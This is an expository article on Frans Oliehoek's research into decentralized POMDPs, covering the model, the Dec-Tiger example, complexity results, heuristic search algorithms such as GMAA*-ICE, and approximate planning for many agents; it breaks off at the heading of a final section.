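# Frans Oliehoek's research on decentralized POMDPs and multi-agent planning

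## The Dec-POMDP model and why it is hard to solve

Frans Oliehoek, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, studies how to compute good plans for teams of agents, such as robots or programs, when each agent sees only part of the situation. Much of his research, he notes in *Research Highlighted*, an overview on his website, concerns a mathematical model called the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It describes a team that shares a single goal and acts over multiple time steps in an uncertain environment. Each member must choose its actions based only on its own observations.

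Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of robots that empty the bins in an office building. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes two, and nobody knows in advance how fast the bins will fill. Each robot knows its own battery level but not its partner's, and its sensors reach only the nearest bins. Constant radio contact would overload the office network and waste power. A programmer might be able to write good instructions for one robot by hand. Predicting how two robots' instructions will work together is much harder, so Oliehoek and Amato want an algorithm to compute the instructions from a description of the problem.

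### From one agent to a team

The simplest model in the family is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a single agent. At each time step the agent sees the environment's state s, takes an action a and earns a reward R(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability Pr(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state and time step. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon h, the number of time steps the agent acts.

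In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) the agent no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation o, which may be noisy or incomplete. It can still keep a belief b, a probability for each state given everything it has done and observed, and update it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(s′, o | s, a) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum runs over the states the environment may have been in, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one. The agent loses nothing by replacing its whole history with the belief, so a POMDP policy only has to map beliefs to actions. The belief also lets the agent take the value of information into account, since an action that brings no immediate reward may be worth taking because it makes the agent more certain about the state.

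A Dec-POMDP extends this to several agents. It has nine components:

- a set of n agents;
- a finite set of states;
- the joint actions a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, made up of one action from each agent's own set;
- the transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a), which depend on the joint action;
- the joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩, of which agent i receives only oᵢ;
- the observation probabilities Pr(o | a, s′);
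- the reward R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
- the horizon h;
- the initial distribution b₀ over states.

The agents do not see each other's actions. They do not see the reward either, since it could reveal something about the state, and in this model agents can learn only through observations. The model treats communication as ordinary actions and observations, such as one agent marking a blackboard and another seeing the mark. The agents act in a decentralized way, but the handbook chapter *Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, 2012) assumes that a single computer plans for the whole team beforehand and gives each agent its own part of the plan.

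Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman introduced the Dec-POMDP under that name in 2000, and David Pynadath and Milind Tambe published an essentially equivalent model in 2002. Economists had studied one-step versions, called team theory, since the 1950s. The best plan is well defined because the agents share a reward. If each agent has a separate reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, where one can look for equilibria but not for a single optimum.

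### Why a belief over states is not enough

An agent can base each action only on its own past actions and observations. If its policy is deterministic, it can reconstruct its past actions from its observations, so the observation history is enough. Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic. Each agent's policy is then a tree with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, and another action at the end of each branch, continuing until the last time step. A joint policy consists of one tree per agent.

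An agent in a Dec-POMDP generally cannot replace its history with a belief over states, as an agent in a POMDP can. Updating that belief requires the joint action and joint observation, and each agent knows only its own part of each. Even a correct belief over states would not be enough to choose the best action, because the reward also depends on what the agent's teammates do at the same time, which depends on what they have observed. Researchers have defined richer beliefs that also cover the teammates' histories or future policies, but computing one requires an assumption about the policies the teammates follow, which the planner is still trying to find. Oliehoek and Amato therefore treat such beliefs as tools for what-if reasoning during planning. No known statistic lets an individual agent discard its history in general without risking a worse plan.

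### The Dec-Tiger problem

A small test problem that Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003 illustrates the difficulty. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are randomly placed again and both agents hear an uninformative sound. Oliehoek and Amato give the following rewards.

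| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, one opens right | −100 | −100 |

The two sounds are the only observations in the model, so an agent cannot tell that it has just met the tiger, and an agent that listened while its partner opened a door cannot tell that the door was opened.

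An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice cannot compute its belief over states without knowing its partner's policy. If the partner listened both times, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the partner opened a door at the second step, the probability is 0.5. The value of the agent's next action also depends on the partner. If the partner did listen both times, opening the right-hand door is worth about +17.9 if the partner opens it too, about +5.7 if the partner listens again, and −100 if the partner opens the other door.

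In the best joint policy for a horizon of three steps, both agents first listen twice. At the third step, an agent that has heard the same side both times opens the opposite door, and an agent that has heard one sound from each side listens again. The first two steps each give a joint reward of −2, for a total of −4. If the tiger is on the left, each agent opens the right-hand door at the third step with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, opens the left-hand door with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and listens with probability 0.255. The case with the tiger on the right is symmetric. Multiplying the two agents' probabilities gives the probability of each joint action.

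| Last step, tiger on the left | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open right | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.440 |
| One opens right, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens left, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open left | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |

The contributions add up to about +9.19, and subtracting the 4 for listening leaves an expected total of about 5.19. The largest loss comes from cases where the agents open different doors, which is also why they wait for a second sound. If both opened a door after hearing one sound, they would choose different doors about a quarter of the time, and their average reward for that step would be −12.2.

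One can also calculate how much reward the agents lose by not sharing what they hear. If they pool their four sounds before the last step, they can both open the door that the majority favours, or both listen if the sounds are tied. The last step then earns about 17.0 and the whole plan about 13.0. The agents hear equally well in both versions, so the whole difference comes from acting on separate information.

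### Counting the joint policies

The direct way to find the best plan is to list every joint policy, compute the value of each and keep the winner. Scoring one of them is straightforward. The planner starts at the last step, where the value is just the reward, and works backwards. For each state s and joint observation history ō, with a the joint action that the policy prescribes after ō, it computes

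V(s, ō) = R(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′, o | s, a) · V(s′, ōo)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and joint observations o, and ōo is the history ō with o added. The cost grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents, but the number of joint policies is by far the bigger obstacle.

Let each agent have |A| actions and |O| possible observations. Before its first action an agent has one history, the empty one. Before its second action it has |O| possible histories, before its third |O|², and so on up to |O|^(h − 1). That makes (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1) histories in all. A policy assigns one of |A| actions to each of them independently, and the team needs n policies, so the number of joint policies is

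|A|^(n(|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1))

The number of joint policies is doubly exponential in the horizon h, meaning that h appears in an exponent of an exponent. In Dec-Tiger, which has two agents, each with three actions and two observations, the formula gives 3⁶ = 729 joint policies for h = 2. Each further step squares the number and multiplies it by nine. At h = 4 there are about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ joint policies, and scoring them all at a million per second would take six and a half years. At h = 6 there are about 1.31 × 10⁶⁰. Dec-Tiger is only a toy problem. A benchmark in which two robots push boxes, with four actions and five observations each, already has about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ joint policies at h = 4.

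### The complexity theorem

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy to solve. A route planner, for example, quickly finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes between two towns. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no comparable shortcut exists for Dec-POMDPs in general. They studied the yes-or-no question of whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least a given number K. With two or more agents, this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class because every other problem in it translates efficiently into each of them. The same question is only P-complete for an MDP, so polynomial-time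 algorithms can answer it, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP.

The upper bound is the easy half of the proof. A joint policy is exponentially large, but a computer can write it down and evaluate it in exponential time if the horizon is smaller than the number of states. Bernstein and colleagues include that condition in their definition of the problem. Without it, the hardness result still holds, but the matching upper bound no longer follows.

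The other half translates tiling, a known NEXP-complete problem, into a Dec-POMDP. The task is to cover an N by N grid with tiles of given types, following rules about which types may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which type belongs in the corner. Because N is written in binary, a short description can specify an enormous grid, and twenty bits are enough for a trillion squares.

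In the Dec-POMDP, coin flips pick the positions of two grid squares, one bit at a time. One agent observes the first position and the other observes the second. Each must then name a tile type for its square. The team receives a reward of 0 if the answers pass every check that applies and −1 otherwise. If the squares are the same, the tile types must match; if they are neighbours, the types must satisfy the rule for neighbours; and if the first square is the corner, its tile must be the corner type. The environment needs only a small number of states because it tracks only whether the positions are equal or adjacent as the bits come in. Storing both positions would take exponentially many states.

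If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand, answer from it and always receive a reward of 0. Conversely, a joint policy with an expected reward of exactly 0 must pass the checks for every pair of squares that the coin flips could produce. The check on equal squares forces both agents to answer from the same tiling, and the remaining checks force that tiling to be consistent. Deciding whether the team can reach 0 therefore decides whether a consistent tiling exists. The argument depends on the agents being separated, because a single agent that saw both positions could make up a fitting pair of answers for each question without having a tiling.

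Complexity theorists have proved that P and NEXP are different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm for finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs can exist. One does exist for MDPs, and nobody has ruled one out for POMDPs. Oliehoek makes the stronger claim that the worst case takes doubly exponential time, assuming, as is widely believed, that NEXP differs from EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve outright in exponential time. That assumption implies only that exponential time is not enough, so Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in a longer paper under the same title, write "super-exponential". The exhaustive search described above does take doubly exponential time.

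### Easier and harder variants

Even finding a nearly optimal plan is hard in the worst case. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* that finding a joint policy whose value is within a fixed ε of the optimum is still NEXP-complete. The tiling problem illustrates why. If no consistent tiling exists, every joint policy fails on at least one of the N⁴ possible pairs of squares. That failure is rare, but a large enough penalty makes the expected loss greater than ε, and even a very large penalty takes few digits to write down.

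Planning can be hard even when no part of the state is hidden from the team as a whole. In a decentralized MDP (Dec-MDP), the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. The 2000 paper showed that this case is NEXP-complete for three or more agents, by adding to a two-agent problem an agent that observes everything but cannot affect anything. The two-agent case remained open until 2002, when Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is also NEXP-complete, using a more elaborate tiling construction. At least one agent now has to see each part of the state, but if the agents learned that their squares were neighbours before naming their tiles, they could adapt their answers. The environment therefore works out how the squares relate only after the agents have named their tiles and then repeated their positions. To discourage false repetitions, it remembers one randomly chosen bit of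 each position and penalizes an agent for repeating that bit wrongly, and neither agent knows which of its own bits will be checked.

Strong independence between the agents makes the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, considered two robots that try to meet on a grid, where each robot knows its own location and neither affects the other's movements or observations. Each robot can choose its actions using only its current location and the time, so its policy can be a small table instead of an exponentially large tree. As a result, Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations are NP-complete. They remain hard because the reward still depends on the agents jointly; if the reward also splits into a separate part for each agent, the problem becomes a set of ordinary MDPs. The NP result requires that the observations jointly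 reveal the state, and Goldman and Zilberstein left the case without that condition open. Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that very small relaxations of the independence assumptions bring back the complexity of the general case.

With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question correctly for every instance. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for POMDPs in 1999, and it also holds for Dec-POMDPs because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

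These worst-case results all show that every algorithm must be slow on some instances, but not that the office robots are among them. The tiling instances are designed to be extreme. A single misplaced tile in a grid of a trillion squares can change the answer, so the planner cannot ignore any history. Many problems are less demanding. In the three-step Dec-Tiger plan, an agent that has heard left and then right is in the same position as one that has heard right and then left, so a planner that treats these histories as one has fewer cases to consider. Oliehoek and colleagues later developed search methods that merge such equivalent histories and still guarantee the best plan.

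## Exact planning by heuristic search, from 2005

Exhaustive search evaluates every joint policy to the last step, even when its first few actions already make it hopeless. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in *MAA\**, showed how to reject such plans early. Their algorithm, multi-agent A* (MAA*), adapts A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes, and builds joint policies forwards in time. A partial joint policy φᵗ fixes the team's decision rules for the first t steps. Its score is

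V̂(φᵗ) = expected reward over the first t steps + H(φᵗ)

where H estimates what the remaining steps can add. H must be admissible, which here means that it never falls below what the best continuation would earn.

MAA* repeatedly takes the partial joint policy with the highest score and extends it by one step. Once it has a complete joint policy, it can discard every partial one whose score is no higher than the complete policy's true value. This never rules out a better policy, because a partial policy's score is never lower than the value of its best completion. When no partial policies remain, the best complete joint policy found is optimal.

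To compute H, Szer and colleagues assume that the agents learn the true state after step t and then act as a single agent. This cannot lower their reward, because agents can always ignore extra information, and the resulting MDP is easy to solve. They tested the method on BroadcastChannel, in which two agents share a channel and their messages collide if both send at once. For four steps, MAA* evaluated about 33.6 million pairs of policies, 3% of the total. It also solved four-step Dec-Tiger, which apparently no general exact algorithm had done before, although the longest runs took hours.

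Almost all of that work is in the last step. Before the fourth action in Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has eight possible histories and three actions to choose from after each, so every three-step joint policy has 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 extensions. Sven Seuken and Shlomo Zilberstein concluded in 2008 that MAA* could plan at most one step further ahead than brute force.

### Each time step as a game

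Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, described each extension as a collaborative Bayesian game, a one-step decision in which agents with private information and identical payoffs choose actions together. An agent's private information is its history. The partial joint policy φᵗ determines the probability of each joint history θ, and a payoff Q(θ, a) gives the expected reward from taking joint action a after θ and continuing from there. The solution is the joint decision rule δ that maximizes

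Σ Pr(θ | φᵗ) · Q(θ, δ(θ))

where the sum runs over joint histories. After two listening steps in Dec-Tiger, each agent has four histories, which makes sixteen combinations. The probability that both agents heard the tiger on the left twice is 0.261. The probability that the first agent heard left twice while the second heard right twice is only 0.016.

With the right payoffs, solving these games in order from the first step to the last produces an optimal joint policy. Oliehoek and colleagues define the right payoffs in two ways. One definition starts from an optimal joint policy π*:

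Q*(θ, a) = R(θ, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | θ, a) · Q*(θ′, π*(θ′))

Here R(θ, a) is the expected immediate reward, and θ′ is θ followed by a and o. The definition shows that suitable payoffs exist, but using it requires the policy the planner is looking for. In an MDP, a planner can avoid this problem by working backwards from the last step. In a Dec-POMDP, however, the best decision rule for the next step depends on how likely each joint history is, which depends on earlier decision rules that a backward computation has not yet reached.

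The other definition, Q*(θ, φᵗ⁺¹), takes the earlier decisions as an explicit argument and specifies the best continuation for every possible past, including pasts that no optimal team would produce. Oliehoek and colleagues call this version sequentially rational, a term from game theory. A planner can compute it backwards without knowing π*, but the number of pasts grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, so the method is feasible only for tiny problems.

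### Three upper bounds

Cheaper payoffs come from giving the agents more information than they really have. QMDP assumes that they will see the state from the next step on. QPOMDP assumes that they share all observations instantly, so that one planner can act on the joint belief. QBG assumes that they share observations with a delay of one step, so each agent knows everything up to the previous step plus its own latest observation. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that

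Q* ≤ QBG ≤ QPOMDP ≤ QMDP

The proof treats the original problem as one in which messages take the whole horizon to arrive. Agents that receive messages sooner can act as if the messages had arrived later, so a shorter delay never lowers the best achievable value.

For Dec-Tiger with three steps, one can calculate the bounds by hand. Agents that could always see the tiger would open the treasure door together at every step and earn 60. (QMDP keeps the state hidden during the current action, so its value at the start is 38.) If the agents shared their observations instantly, the value would be about 13.02. With a one-step delay, they listen twice, and before the last step each knows both agents' first sounds but only its own second one. The best plan, worth about 8.82, is then to open a door if the first sounds agreed and otherwise listen again. The table lists these values alongside the search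 effort that Oliehoek and colleagues measured for four steps.

| Assumption | Value, 3 steps | Partial joint policies evaluated, 4 steps | Search time, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State visible (QMDP) | 60 | 37.5 billion | 5 days |
| Observations shared instantly (QPOMDP) | 13.02 | 560 million | 99 minutes |
| Observations shared after one step (QBG) | 8.82 | 301 million | 53 minutes |
| No sharing (true optimum) | 5.19 | | |

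Each three-step joint policy has 43,046,721 extensions, so the totals imply that the search had to extend 872 of these policies with QMDP, 13 with QPOMDP and 7 with QBG. The tighter bounds take longer to compute, but here the extra time was under a second.

### Generalized MAA*

The 2008 paper combines these ideas in a family of algorithms called Generalized MAA* (GMAA*). Each algorithm keeps a pool of partial joint policies, selects one, expands it by constructing the Bayesian game for the next step, and prunes candidates that cannot beat the best complete joint policy found so far. The algorithms differ in how many solutions of the game they keep.

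If the algorithm keeps all the solutions, it is MAA*, and an admissible heuristic guarantees an optimal result. If it keeps only the best one, it makes a single pass through the time steps. This variant, forward-sweep policy computation, follows an approach that Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues proposed in 2004. It is fast, but it guarantees an optimal result only if the payoffs are Q*. k-GMAA* keeps the k best solutions and, in general, doesn't guarantee an optimal result either.

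The fast variants often did well anyway. On four-step Dec-Tiger, a forward sweep with QPOMDP or QBG found the optimal plan, worth 4.80, while QMDP led to a plan worth 3.19 because it overvalued opening a door at the third step. With QPOMDP or QBG, keeping two candidates was enough to find the optimum in every experiment. But a tighter bound did not always give a better plan. When the tiger started on the left with probability 0.8, a four-step forward sweep found the optimum with QMDP but missed it with QPOMDP.

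### Merging histories without loss

Better heuristics reduce the number of nodes to expand, but each expansion can still produce a doubly exponential number of children. In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013) combined techniques from their 2009 and 2011 conference papers to reduce the number of children generated.

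Their clustering technique merges two histories of an agent, θᵢ and θᵢ′, if

Pr(s, θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) = Pr(s, θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ′)

for every state s and every combination θ₋ᵢ of the other agents' histories. The two histories then tell the agent exactly the same about the environment and about what its teammates have seen. Whatever policies the teammates follow from there, the same continuation is best after both. The planner can therefore require the agent to act identically in the two cases without losing any reward. Earlier clustering by Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues compared histories by their approximate payoffs and could not guarantee the quality of the final plan.

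In Dec-Tiger, after two listening steps, the histories left-then-right and right-then-left satisfy the condition. Each agent then distinguishes three cases instead of four, and the number of joint decision rules for the third step falls from 6,561 to 729. After three listening steps, only the number of left sounds matters, so each agent has four cases instead of eight, and the number of joint rules falls from 43,046,721 to 6,561.

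Equivalent histories remain equivalent when the agent takes the same action and receives the same observation after both. The algorithm can therefore extend the merged histories from the previous step and merge again, without listing all the original ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because other histories could share a best continuation under particular teammate policies. Checking for those histories would require knowing the policies in advance.

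### Generating children only when needed

For problems that allow little merging, Oliehoek and colleagues added incremental expansion, which generates a node's children in descending order of score. If the best child scores 6, the algorithm adds it to the list and puts the parent back with a score of 6, since no remaining child can score higher. It generates the next child only if the parent reaches the top of the list again. Szer and colleagues had already generated children one at a time, but not in order of score, so they could not lower the parent's score in this way.

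The algorithm runs a second A* search inside each Bayesian game to produce the children in order. The combined method, GMAA*-ICE, expands the same sequence of partial joint policies as the version with clustering alone and is still guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy. It saves time and memory when most children are never needed, but adds overhead when the search needs nearly all of them.

### What the experiments reached

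The main experiments used seven two-agent benchmarks, with limits of 2 GB of memory and one hour of running time. In GridSmall, two robots try to meet on a two-by-two grid. FireFighting has three burning houses. In Hotel 1, travel agents assign customers to hotels with limited room. Recycling Robots is a small version of the office example. The table gives the longest horizon that each version solved with QBG. The times are for the search with both techniques at that horizon and exclude computing the heuristic.

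| Benchmark | GMAA* | With clustering | With both techniques | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 4 | 5 | 6 | 46 s |
| GridSmall | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.04 s |
| Box Pushing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 313 s |
| FireFighting | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.07 s |
| Hotel 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0.01 s or less |
| Recycling Robots | 4 | 60 | 70 | 29 s |
| BroadcastChannel | 5 | 900 | 900 | 11 s |

The spread mostly reflects how much structure each problem has. In BroadcastChannel, the observations reveal only which joint action the team took, which the agents already know from the plan. All histories therefore merge into one at every step, so solving the problem for 900 steps is little evidence of how the solver would perform on harder problems. Even on BroadcastChannel, the solver ran out of memory at 800 steps but succeeded at 900. Oliehoek and colleagues attribute such reversals to horizons with many nearly optimal plans,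 which force the search to backtrack.

FireFighting was also easier at six steps than at five. The best six-step plan starts by sending both agents to the middle house, where they are certain to put out the fire, so they learn nothing new from their observations and their histories merge. The best five-step plan sends them to different houses. The version with clustering alone ran out of memory at five steps but solved the six-step problem in 0.08 seconds.

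Computing the heuristic was often the bottleneck. For GridSmall with four steps, QBG took 67 seconds to compute, and the search took at most 0.01 seconds. A hybrid format, which stores values by history for early steps and as vectors over states for later ones, saved enough memory to reach several of the longer horizons. In four of the seven benchmarks, computing the heuristic still exceeded the limits before the search did. In Dec-Tiger, the obstacle was the size of the later Bayesian games, because the solver must find a game's optimal solution before it can return even the first child.

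Three other exact methods served as baselines. The strongest was DP-IPG, a dynamic programming method that builds plans backwards from the last step. It took 2,286 seconds on four-step Dec-Tiger, while GMAA*-ICE took about 0.04 seconds, including the time to compute the heuristic. DP-IPG did better on Hotel 1, where it reached 15 steps and GMAA*-ICE reached 9. In most local situations in that problem, one action is clearly best, so few plans remain to consider.

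The exact results also made it possible to measure how far a leading approximate method falls short of the optimum. On three-step Box Pushing, the method found a plan worth 53.04, compared with an optimum of 66.08. Progress was slower with more than two agents. In a version of FireFighting where each agent can reach only two houses, the exact search handled six agents for two steps and four agents for four steps within a twelve-hour limit.

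### A sufficient statistic for planning

Each node in these searches stores a complete partial joint policy. Oliehoek showed in 2013 that a planner can replace it with a distribution over states and joint observation histories:

σᵗ(s, ō) = Pr(s, ō | b₀, φᵗ)

This plan-time sufficient statistic contains everything about the past that affects future rewards. If the team uses the joint decision rule δ at step t, the next statistic is

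σᵗ⁺¹(s′, ōo) = Σₛ σᵗ(s, ō) · Pr(s′, o | s, δ(ō))

Unlike the belief update in a POMDP, this formula has no divisor. The planner works before the agents have observed anything, so it keeps every possible history along with its probability, and the update is deterministic.

In Dec-Tiger, for example, eight of the nine joint actions at the first step open at least one door. Each of these resets the problem, so all eight lead to the same statistic, and the planner can keep only the one with the highest immediate reward.

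The statistic also gives a proper value function. With U for the update above, the best total reward from step t on is

Vₜ(σ) = max over δ of [ Σ σ(s, ō) · R(s, δ(ō)) + Vₜ₊₁(U(σ, δ)) ]

For any fixed continuation, the expected reward is a sum of terms σ(s, ō) · V(s, ō), so it is linear in σ. The optimal value is the maximum over finitely many deterministic continuations, so it is piecewise linear and convex in σ. POMDP value functions have the same shape, which many POMDP solvers exploit.

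The problem therefore becomes a POMDP with a single planner. The hidden state is the pair (s, ō), and the statistic σ serves as the belief. The planner's actions are joint decision rules, and it receives no observations. The problem is still hard because both σ and the set of decision rules grow rapidly with the horizon.

Other researchers reached closely related reductions at about the same time. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis did so in control theory, Liam MacDermed and Charles Isbell by compressing beliefs, and Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues by recasting the Dec-POMDP as an MDP with continuous states. Dibangoye's term for the statistic, "occupancy state", has become common. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), for example, credits a 2016 paper by his group with the theorem that the occupancy state is sufficient, updates deterministically and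 has a convex value function. Mahajan had already described a dynamic program over decision rules in 2008. According to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), that program finds the best plan only within a given class of policies with restricted memory, while Dibangoye and colleagues' version covers policies that use the full history.

### Later solvers

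Dibangoye and colleagues used the occupancy state to build a solver that groups similar histories and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value, so a user can stop it early and know how far the current plan might be from the best. The solver scaled further on several standard benchmarks, but its running time remains exponential, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes. Limiting the agents to a window of recent observations makes it faster but produces worse plans whenever older observations matter. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026), which applies the same statistic to two opposing players, identifies the enormous set of decision rules as the remaining difficulty.

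In 2023 Wietze Koops, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Thiago Simão published an exact algorithm that builds on MAA*. It constructs each decision rule one observation history at a time, so no node has a doubly exponential number of children. It also computes its heuristic recursively during the search rather than beforehand, which removes the bottleneck that stopped GMAA*-ICE on several benchmarks.

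A follow-up, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024), gives up the guarantee of optimality to reach horizons of up to 2,000 steps. Its plans can be compared with the 2013 results. On BroadcastChannel with 500 steps, the methods it compares achieve values between 450.56 and 452.73, and the exact optimum is 452.74. On Hotel 1, which GMAA*-ICE could solve only up to nine steps, it reports a value of 10,002.2 for 2,000 steps. The known optimal values rise by exactly 5 with each step after the fourth, and extending that pattern to 2,000 steps gives the same number.

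## Planning for many agents, from 2008

The exact solvers described so far ran mostly on teams of two. Merging histories and generating children on demand help with longer horizons, but do little to help with larger teams. If each agent has two actions and two observations, a team of three has 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, joint policies for four steps, and a team of 100 has 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁴⁵¹.

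Even writing down the model becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) gives the sizes of a firefighting problem with three actions per agent. The problem has 243 states and 81 joint actions with four agents, and 177,147 states and 59,049 joint actions with ten. A full table of transition probabilities for ten agents would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries.

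Oliehoek's work on larger teams relies on the fact that most agents in many such problems affect each other only locally. A firefighter at one end of a street, for example, hardly affects a colleague at the other end, at least for the next few steps.

### Splitting the reward by house

Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*, studied a version of the model that makes this locality explicit. In a factored Dec-POMDP the state is a set of variables, and each variable has its own probability table, which covers only the variables and actions that directly affect it. The reward is a sum of terms,

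R(s, a) = Σₑ Rₑ(xₑ, aₑ)

where xₑ and aₑ are the few variables and actions that matter for term e. Ranjit Nair and colleagues had used factored models in 2005, but only for agents that cannot affect each other's states or observations. That restriction excludes tasks such as two robots carrying a chair. The 2008 analysis drops it, although a problem without local structure gains nothing from the new format.

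In the main example, n agents stand along a row of n + 1 houses, and agent i can fight the fire at house i or house i + 1. Each house has a fire level, and at every step the team loses points equal to the sum of these levels. Two agents at the same house put out its fire completely. A single agent lowers the level by one, with certainty if no neighbouring house is burning and with probability 0.6 otherwise. If no agent is at a burning house, its level rises with probability 0.8 if a neighbour is burning and 0.4 if not. Each agent observes only whether there are flames at its own location. This observation is unreliable, and an agent at a house that is not burning still observes flames with probability 0.2.

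With three agents and four houses, the expected reward splits as follows.

| Reward term | Fire levels that matter | Actions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | Houses 1 and 2 | Agent 1 |
| House 2 | Houses 1, 2 and 3 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| House 3 | Houses 2, 3 and 4 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| House 4 | Houses 3 and 4 | Agent 3 |

No term involves both agent 1 and agent 3. At the last step, the planner can therefore go through agent 2's possible decision rules and, for each one, find the best rules for agents 1 and 3 separately. In a four-step problem, each agent has eight histories before its last action, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Trying every combination would mean evaluating 256³ (about 16.8 million) joint rules. Optimizing agents 1 and 3 separately requires only 2 × 256² = 131,072 evaluations.

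Earlier steps do not split as well as the last one. The last reward for house 1 depends on the fire levels at houses 1 and 2 and on agent 1's action, which depends on what agent 1 has observed. One step earlier, house 3 and agent 2 also matter, because they affect the fire at house 2. Another step back, house 4 and agent 3 matter because they affect house 3. With three agents, the reward for house 1 then depends on every house and agent. In a longer row, the dependence spreads by one house and one agent with each step back.

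Oliehoek and colleagues therefore used the split only at the last step, where exact search spends most of its time. For three agents and four steps, the running time fell from 4,834 seconds to 13, with the same optimal value of −7.46. For two and three steps, the overhead made the new method slower. The method did not allow for larger teams, because at the earlier steps the search still had to consider the whole team's joint decisions.

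### Transfer planning

Planning for much larger teams required giving up the guarantee of optimality. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) notes that, because even nearly optimal planning is hard in the worst case, any computationally efficient method must make approximations with no bound on the error.

*Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2013) builds its method on the forward sweep, which solves one Bayesian game per time step and never backtracks. The sweep needs an estimate of future reward that splits into small terms. QMDP and QPOMDP take too much computation for a large team, and they do not split because the shared information they assume makes all the agents interdependent after one backward step.

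Transfer planning takes the estimates from smaller problems. For five firefighters and six houses, the planner divides the team into overlapping pairs of neighbours. It solves a source problem with two agents and three houses, using QMDP for example, and reuses the resulting value function Q₂ for every pair:

Q(θ, a) = Q₂(θ₁, θ₂, a₁, a₂) + Q₂(θ₂, θ₃, a₂, a₃) + Q₂(θ₃, θ₄, a₃, a₄) + Q₂(θ₄, θ₅, a₄, a₅)

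Here θᵢ is agent i's history and aᵢ is its action. The sum is not a realistic estimate of the team's total reward, because the pairs overlap and houses 3 and 4 are each counted three times. It is also not an admissible heuristic, but a forward sweep does not require one.

The pairs stay the same at every time step, even though the true dependence spreads. Oliehoek and colleagues expect an agent's influence to fade with distance in many problems. They chose the groups by hand.

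Two more approximations keep each step manageable. The exact distribution over states and joint histories is too large to store, so the planner tracks the probabilities of each fire level and each agent's history almost as if they were independent. It solves the game with Max-Sum, which passes messages between local payoffs and decisions. Each decision is one agent's action after one history. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents in a payoff term, which is two here, but not with the number of agents in the team.

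### How good the large plans are

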